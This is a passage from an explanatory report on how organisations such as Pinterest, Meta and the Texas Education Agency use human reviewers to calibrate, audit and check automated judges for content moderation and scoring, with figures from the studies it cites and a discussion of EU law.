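Regular meetings let reviewers deal with the gaps they find. These are often called calibration meetings, though they calibrate the reviewers rather than the automated evaluators. Five reviewers could spend their weekly hour on the posts that divided them most. Each should write down an answer and a reason beforehand, because otherwise a senior colleague who speaks first may decide the outcome. The forum should use those first answers to measure consistency, since answers given after a discussion are no longer independent.

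A meeting helps only the people who attend and remember it, so its conclusions should become written precedents. After a dispute over the beginner who asked "Where did you learn this?", the forum might record:

- **Facts:** a member asks where someone learned a technique, and that person links to their own paid course.
- **Answer:** violation, because a question about someone's training is not a request for a course.
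- **What would change the answer:** the member also asks for a recommendation.
- **Valid for:** version 4 of the spam policy.

Precedents might steady reviewers' standards by giving them something fixed to compare a new post with, besides the last few posts they saw. But in laboratory tests, Lyu and colleagues report that showing people examples did not affect how their standards shifted when targets became rare. The examples were simple images with no reasons attached, so written precedents may work better. Still, the case for precedents and meetings rests more on common sense than on controlled tests.

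### Second readings and majority votes

A second reviewer can reveal disagreements that a single reviewer can't see. Chrome for Developers suggests that a second expert check a small part of the first expert's work, and that the team stop labelling and fix the criteria if the two disagree. For calibration, the second reviewer should answer blind. Two reviewers can't break a tie, so some organisations use three and take the majority answer.

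Majority votes correct independent mistakes well. If three reviewers are each right 90% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, at least two will be right 97% of the time (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972). Pinterest saw a modest benefit from majority voting.

Voting can increase errors when most reviewers misunderstand a rule. If each of three reviewers has a 40% chance of reading a difficult clause correctly, the majority will be right 35% of the time. Voting also hides disagreement if the forum stores only the winning answer, and an automated judge tuned to that label may become confident about a post that divided the reviewers.

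When their three raters disagreed strongly about a conversation, Singh and colleagues sensibly sent it to a fourth, senior rater instead of taking a majority vote. A forum could use votes for routine posts and refer disputes about the meaning of a rule to the policy team. In both cases, it should keep all the original answers so that it can later tell a unanimous label from one decided by a single vote.

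## How organisations divide the work

Pinterest, Meta and the Texas Education Agency all use human decisions to train or check automated judges, but they differ in who makes the final decision. Two Meta employees have also described a system that assesses AI agents that answer businesses' customers.

| System | Who decides | Who labels | Who may change the judge | Who checks the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
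| Pinterest | Ordinary reviewers and models | Specialists | Engineers, who edit the prompt | Specialists, whose labels test reviewers and models alike |
| Business agents | A judge and a reviewer, or a second reviewer if they disagree | The same reviewers, whom experts can overrule | The team that runs the judge | Top annotators, who audit a sample |
| Texas school tests | A scoring engine, or a person if the engine is unsure | Human scorers, before the engine goes into use | The agency and its contractors | Human scorers, who mark a random sample |
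| Facebook and Instagram | Language models for a growing share of cases, people for the most serious | Reviewers, partly through past decisions on appeals | Meta's own experts | Meta's own experts, and the Oversight Board in the cases it takes |

### Pinterest's specialists

Pinterest comes closest to the arrangement with tiers of seniority. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels. Policy experts write the rules and have the final say on how to interpret them. Specialists produce the labels for the golden set. Leads, who are experienced reviewers, oversee the quality of the large workforce below them. Pinterest calls the members of that workforce agents, whether they are ordinary human reviewers, language models or older classifiers.

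Pinterest measures human reviewers and models against the same golden set. If the reviewers agree with each other but not with the specialists, they probably share a misunderstanding, and Pinterest may retrain them all on that part of the policy. If the reviewers disagree with each other, the policy may be ambiguous or their training may be poor.

Specialists' time is expensive, so the golden set is small and Pinterest chooses its contents for variety. Software sorts images into 256 groups by visual content and calculates the share of groups that appear in the set. A set with images from 192 groups would cover 75%. New candidates come from sources such as user reports and the samples Pinterest draws to measure prevalence. A small model estimates how likely each candidate is to belong to the existing set, and specialists label the least likely ones first.

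The golden set deliberately contains more edge cases than ordinary content does, and the set for adult content has a balance of violations and acceptable items. Error rates on the golden set therefore don't apply to ordinary posts.

Engineers may change a prompt and test it on the golden set straight away. A team can decide in advance how good a prompt must be before it goes live, for example 5% better than a non-expert reviewer on a chosen measure. Repeated tuning on the same items can inflate a prompt's score, but each new release of the golden set adds items that nobody has used for tuning.

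When Pinterest changes a policy, specialists relabel the existing golden set under the new rules. Comparing the old and new labels shows, before anyone edits a prompt, which kinds of content the change affects. Pinterest then measures every reviewer and model against the new labels alone. It keeps each release of the set unchanged and records the policy version behind every label, so it can reproduce earlier results.

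Tian and colleagues argue that this is enough to detect a judge that has become worse at applying the unchanged rules, because its overall score would fall. But gains on the changed rules could hide the loss. Suppose the new policy changes the labels of 100 items in 1,000. With a revised prompt, the judge gets 60 more of those right but 40 more of the other 900 wrong. Its overall score rises by 20 items, so detecting the loss would require a separate score for the unchanged items.

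Pinterest also checks for drift in the language model that measures prevalence. That model replaced majority votes by three reviewers and made labelling more than 30 times cheaper. A gradual decline in its quality could bias the prevalence figure without anyone noticing.

One check tests whether the model handles new kinds of content by running it on the newest items in the golden set. The other runs the same model and prompt on the old release that Pinterest used to set the baseline. Because the items and prompt are unchanged, a different score suggests a technical fault or randomness in the model's output.

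The first check is harder to interpret. Pinterest picks new items partly because they differ from the old ones, so a lower score may only mean that the new items are more difficult. A random sample of recent posts would help distinguish this from a real change on the platform.

### How Pinterest's models compare with one reviewer

Pinterest publishes its benchmark figures only as percentage-point differences from those of a single non-expert reviewer. Engineers tuned some prompts to keep the false positive rate low and others to balance false positives against missed violations. The last column gives informedness, which is sensitivity minus the false positive rate. A judge that guesses has an informedness of zero.

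| Labeller | Accuracy | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Informedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three reviewers | +3.6 | +4.0 | −2.8 | +6.8 |
| GPT-5, balanced | +0.9 | +13.5 | +16.5 | −3.0 |
| GPT-5, few false positives | −5.8 | −10.3 | −0.5 | −9.8 |
| GPT-4.1, balanced | −3.2 | +9.0 | +20.0 | −11.0 |
| GPT-4o, balanced | −4.1 | +6.6 | +18.9 | −12.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, few false positives | −6.7 | +17.3 | +39.9 | −22.6 |
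| Gemini 2.5 Pro, few false positives | −7.0 | +19.5 | +43.5 | −24.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, balanced | −6.9 | +22.5 | +47.7 | −25.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, balanced | −10.9 | +22.6 | +57.2 | −34.6 |

Tian and colleagues conclude that the models perform about as well as one non-expert reviewer. That fits the F1 scores, which ranged from 6.8 points below the reviewer's to 3.1 above. But no model matched the reviewer's informedness, and most caught more violations than the reviewer only by also flagging far more items that were acceptable.

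Gemini 2.5 Flash with the balanced prompt missed 22.6 percentage points fewer violations than the reviewer, so the reviewer must have missed at least 22.6% of them. An automated judge can therefore match a single reviewer on this material and still miss many violations.

The false positives would matter more on a real platform, where violations are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 posts break the rules. With sensitivity 13.5 points higher, GPT-5 would catch about 14 more violations, but with a false positive rate 16.5 points higher, it would also flag about 1,630 more acceptable posts. The real number of false positives should be lower, since ordinary posts are easier to judge than those in the golden set. These models are also old by now, and Pinterest combines several labellers in its live systems.

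### An audit of judges and reviewers together

*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) gives reviewers a larger part in the judge's work. The study's AI agents answer customers using each business's own catalogue, price list and written procedures. The judge must decide whether a conversation succeeded. If it failed, the judge must also decide whether the agent made a mistake or the business never supplied the necessary information, because different people fix those problems.

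The judge and a reviewer first assess each sampled conversation independently. If they agree, their answer becomes the label. If they disagree, a stronger reviewer sees both answers and the judge's reasoning, then decides. Top annotators audit a sample of the decisions, and a smaller group of experts can override them. Because the stronger reviewer sees the earlier answers, anchoring can still affect the disputed conversations.

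A disagreement can lead the team to correct the reviewer, reword the guidelines or improve the judge. The team adds settled cases to a golden set, which it uses to test reviewers and decide what work to give them. Some of these cases also appear unmarked in reviewers' normal queues. The team keeps a separate, fixed set to test new versions of the judge.

The judge had been in use for more than a year, and measurements of its parts had looked acceptable, when Luo and Gao first compared its verdicts with audited labels from live conversations. They found that it was no better than guessing at recognising the agent's own failures, with an informedness of −0.022. The people who worked with the judge had been making up for this weakness.

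By the final audit, the judge's score had risen to 0.550 for the agent's own failures and 0.686 for missing business information. People working with the judge scored 0.611 and 0.553, respectively. With a score of 0.550, if the agent's true failure rate fell by 10 percentage points, the judge's figures would show a fall of only about 5.5 points, provided that the judge's error rates stayed the same.

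The combined process did better than either part alone at recognising completed tasks. For one agent, the judge was 75.6% accurate, people were 67.9% accurate, and the two together were 82.1% accurate. For another, the judge and people were each 75.0% accurate alone and 81.7% accurate together. Luo and Gao report no confidence intervals, so some of the advantage may be due to chance.

Auditing the reviewers also led to changes. Tests every two weeks prompted the team to reassign reviewers more than 70 times. After an investigation on one product, the share of failed conversations that the process caught rose from 58% to 80%. On another, the share of knowledge gaps it caught rose from 24% to 81%.

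Over four and a half months, the judge's informedness rose by between 0.17 and 0.55 on four measures, while the reviewers' rose by between 0.11 and 0.16. Luo and Gao can't separate the causes of these gains, because the guidelines, the judge, the reviewers' training and the audit sample all changed during that time. The judge and the reviewers then stopped improving for about ten weeks.

After that, the reviewers' labels no longer differed from the audit's on any measure. Luo and Gao sensibly say that this made the reviewers' accuracy unmeasurable rather than perfect. They don't explain the cause, but the auditors may have begun to rely on the reviewers' answers. An organisation whose audit suddenly finds no mistakes should check whether the auditors still work independently.

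Reviewers read each conversation after it has ended, so no customer is waiting for their verdict. The study is good evidence about labelling, but it doesn't show how reviewers would cope if they also had to settle a customer's complaint.

### School tests in Texas

Texas uses an automated engine to score written answers in its school tests, known as STAAR, so the scoring decision directly affects the student. The Texas Tribune reported in April 2024 that the Texas Education Agency trained the engine on about 3,000 answers that people had already scored twice.

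The engine sends an answer to a person if it has low confidence in its score or can't handle the answer, such as one with a lot of slang or words in another language. People also score a random sample, which can reveal mistakes in the engine's high-confidence scores. For spring 2024, the agency expected people to rescore about a quarter of all answers, and it planned to hire fewer than 2,000 temporary scorers, compared with about 6,000 the year before.

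### Meta's move to model moderation

Meta has begun to let language models take over much of its moderators' work. In 2025 it wrote that these models were starting to do better than people in some policy areas (WBHM, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*). In March 2026 it announced that it would introduce more advanced systems over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors (Meta, 2026). Those vendors have included Accenture (Bloomberg, *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI*, 2026).

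heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that language models had replaced half of all requests for human review at Meta by June. Accounts of that report disagree on the year of the change. iFeng's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员* (2026), which attributes the figure to four people familiar with the matter, gives 2026, while The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* gives 2025. Meta planned to automate more than 90% of the work for some types of content by the end of 2026.

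Meta trained the models partly on reviewers' past decisions in appeals, according to heise online. Those reviewers were therefore also producing labels for a system that would take over some of their colleagues' work, and perhaps their own. Appeals, like other escalated cases, are a skewed sample.

The supply of new human labels also shrinks as models decide more posts. Suppose reviewers decide 10,000 posts of one type each week, and a model then takes over 9,000 of them. Reviewers now decide only 1,000 a week, probably the hardest ones. Meta can still use the old decisions, but they become less useful as policies and slang change. To keep measuring the model on ordinary posts, Meta has to pay people to label a sample of the posts that the model now decides.

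Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) assigns the remaining human work to expert teams. They write the policies, train the models and validate their performance. They also make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts and decide when the law requires Meta to inform the police. Before a model can enforce the rules, Meta compares its decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. Meta promises to deploy only models that consistently outperform its current methods. It is unclear whether the experts who train a model also validate it.

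### Fewer mistakes on average

Meta told the Guardian in November 2026 that its latest systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more actual violations (quoted in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). In March, Meta had reported larger differences in one area, adult sexual solicitation, where its systems found twice as many violations as its review teams and made over 60% fewer mistakes.

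All of these figures come from Meta's internal tests. Infobae's *Empleados de Meta advierten que la IA borra publicaciones por error* (2026) points out that nobody outside the company has verified the 13% figure, and that it comes without a definition of a mistake or a list of the languages tested. If Meta scored the models against the same kind of reviewer decisions it trained them on, any misreadings the reviewers shared would count as correct.

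Meta also told employees to switch from Google's Gemini, which it had used for moderation, to its own model, Muse Spark, according to heise online. It's therefore unclear which model the published figures describe.

Meta employees gave the Guardian a much more negative account. Heer (2026), in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, quotes the newspaper's 25 November report, in which one employee described "skeleton teams". Some teams had lost half or two-thirds of their staff. Employees said the systems often removed acceptable posts because they misunderstood context, especially in languages other than English. They also said users found it harder to reach a person who could help.

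One employee tried to discuss a problem with a moderation team and found that the whole team had gone. This would affect calibration as well as individual users, because a reviewer who notices the judge misreading a phrase can't get it fixed if nobody remains to receive the report. Știrile ProTV's *Avertisment din interiorul Meta* adds that Meta was cutting full-time employees who handled complex cases as well as lower-paid contractors. In March, Meta had said it planned to strengthen its specialised team.

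Both accounts could be true. Results can be worse in a language that makes up a small part of the test even if the average improves by 13%. A system can also make fewer mistakes per decision but more in total. If a model makes 13% fewer mistakes per post than people but acts on twice as many posts, total mistakes rise by 74% (2 × 0.87 = 1.74). Employees likewise warned that automated mistakes spread further because the systems work much faster.

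The evidence from users is inconclusive. Infobae reports that Repro Uncensored, an organisation that monitors digital censorship, recorded 657 incidents in 44 countries between January and June 2026. Of these, 514 were on Meta's platforms, compared with 210 in all of 2025. Users reported appealing in 296 cases, of which only 98 had a documented reply. These are only the incidents that one organisation documented. They may include correct removals, and AI may not have caused all of them.

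Regular results from a random audit would be more informative, particularly if Meta published them for each language, but the employees' accounts suggest where auditors should look first.

### The Oversight Board's view

The Oversight Board sees possible benefits as well as risks in these changes. Its four co-chairs responded the week after Meta's March announcement. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues write that better models could reduce wrongful removals, give users clearer explanations, improve moderation in neglected languages and spare reviewers some of the worst material.

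They also warn that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. They want Meta to regularly audit how the models perform in practice, retrain them with human involvement and publish its test results. They call for independent oversight whether people or models do the moderating. In June, the Board recommended clearer explanations for disabled accounts and human review of difficult appeals, according to Infobae.

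The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* adds that the Board's cases examine both whether a post should stay up and how Meta's automated systems work. This can expose an error that appeals have failed to fix, as it did with the Colombian police cartoon. However, the Board hears only a few cases and can't change a model itself. Meta has to carry out the Board's decisions on individual posts, but not its wider recommendations.

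### When reviewers train their replacement

TikTok moderators in Berlin who went on strike in July 2025 said that they had trained the AI that was about to take their jobs. Meta's reviewers may conclude the same about their past decisions on appeals.

There is little evidence of how this affects the quality of labels. The closest example is a WIRED report, retold in People Matters' *What's happening inside Meta's AI division?*, about Applied AI, a Meta unit of about 6,500 engineers and product managers. Some had to write coding problems and evaluation tasks to help improve AI models. Employees described low morale and found the work less creative than their previous jobs. The report doesn't show that the tasks they wrote were worse, and moderators have less secure jobs than most engineers.

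The most likely harm is probably carelessness rather than sabotage. A reviewer who expects to lose her job in six months has little reason to spend five minutes on a difficult label. Experienced reviewers may also leave first if they can find other work, which would remove the people best able to correct the judge.

Careless labels can bias a judge in one direction. Suppose 100 of 1,000 posts are violations, spread evenly through the queue, and the judge catches 90 of them. A discouraged reviewer marks 200 of the posts acceptable without reading them. Those 200 posts contain 20 violations, of which the judge flagged 18. Those 18 correct flags look like false alarms, and engineers who adjust the judge to fit her labels will make it too lenient.

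Reviewers might also overrule the judge more often to show that they're still needed. A manager couldn't easily tell this from conscientious work without independent labels on some of the same posts.

Unannounced test cases like those Luo and Gao describe can catch careless reviewers, but they don't motivate reviewers to take care. Paying reviewers to agree with the judge would make the labels worse, and a bonus for accuracy made no clear difference in the experiment by Beck and colleagues. An organisation could instead offer reviewers future roles in the work that remains, such as auditing the judge or writing precedents, and tell them honestly how it will use their decisions. This seems fairer and may produce better labels, but nobody appears to have tested it on moderators.

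### What European law requires

European Union law requires human involvement in some automated decisions, but the two provisions most relevant here don't say who should calibrate the judge.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output correctly, override it, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system recommends. For certain systems that identify people by their faces or other bodily features, the article generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

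The Act's list of high-risk uses includes evaluating learning outcomes, so a European version of the Texas engine would probably fall under Article 14. Ordinary content moderation isn't on the list. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for the listed uses to 2 December 2027. The duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will apply from 2 August 2028.

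Knowing about automation bias does little to protect labels from it. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, people who knew that suggestions came from AI still moved towards them. Article 14 doesn't require blind review or specify whether an overseer's decisions may later be used as labels.

Article 20(6) of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms to decide users' complaints about moderation decisions under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff, and "not solely on the basis of automated means". Small companies are generally exempt, so the craft forum would probably not have to comply. A large platform could presumably let a model draft the answer to a complaint, as long as qualified staff supervised the decision. Article 20(6) doesn't specify how closely staff must look at each case, or whether they may also train or test the model.

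Article 15 of the same law requires platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation. Article 42 requires very large platforms, such as Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest, to publish these indicators for each official EU language. Neither article prescribes a method, so a platform could apparently calculate its error rate from the decisions of reviewers who had already seen the automated verdict.
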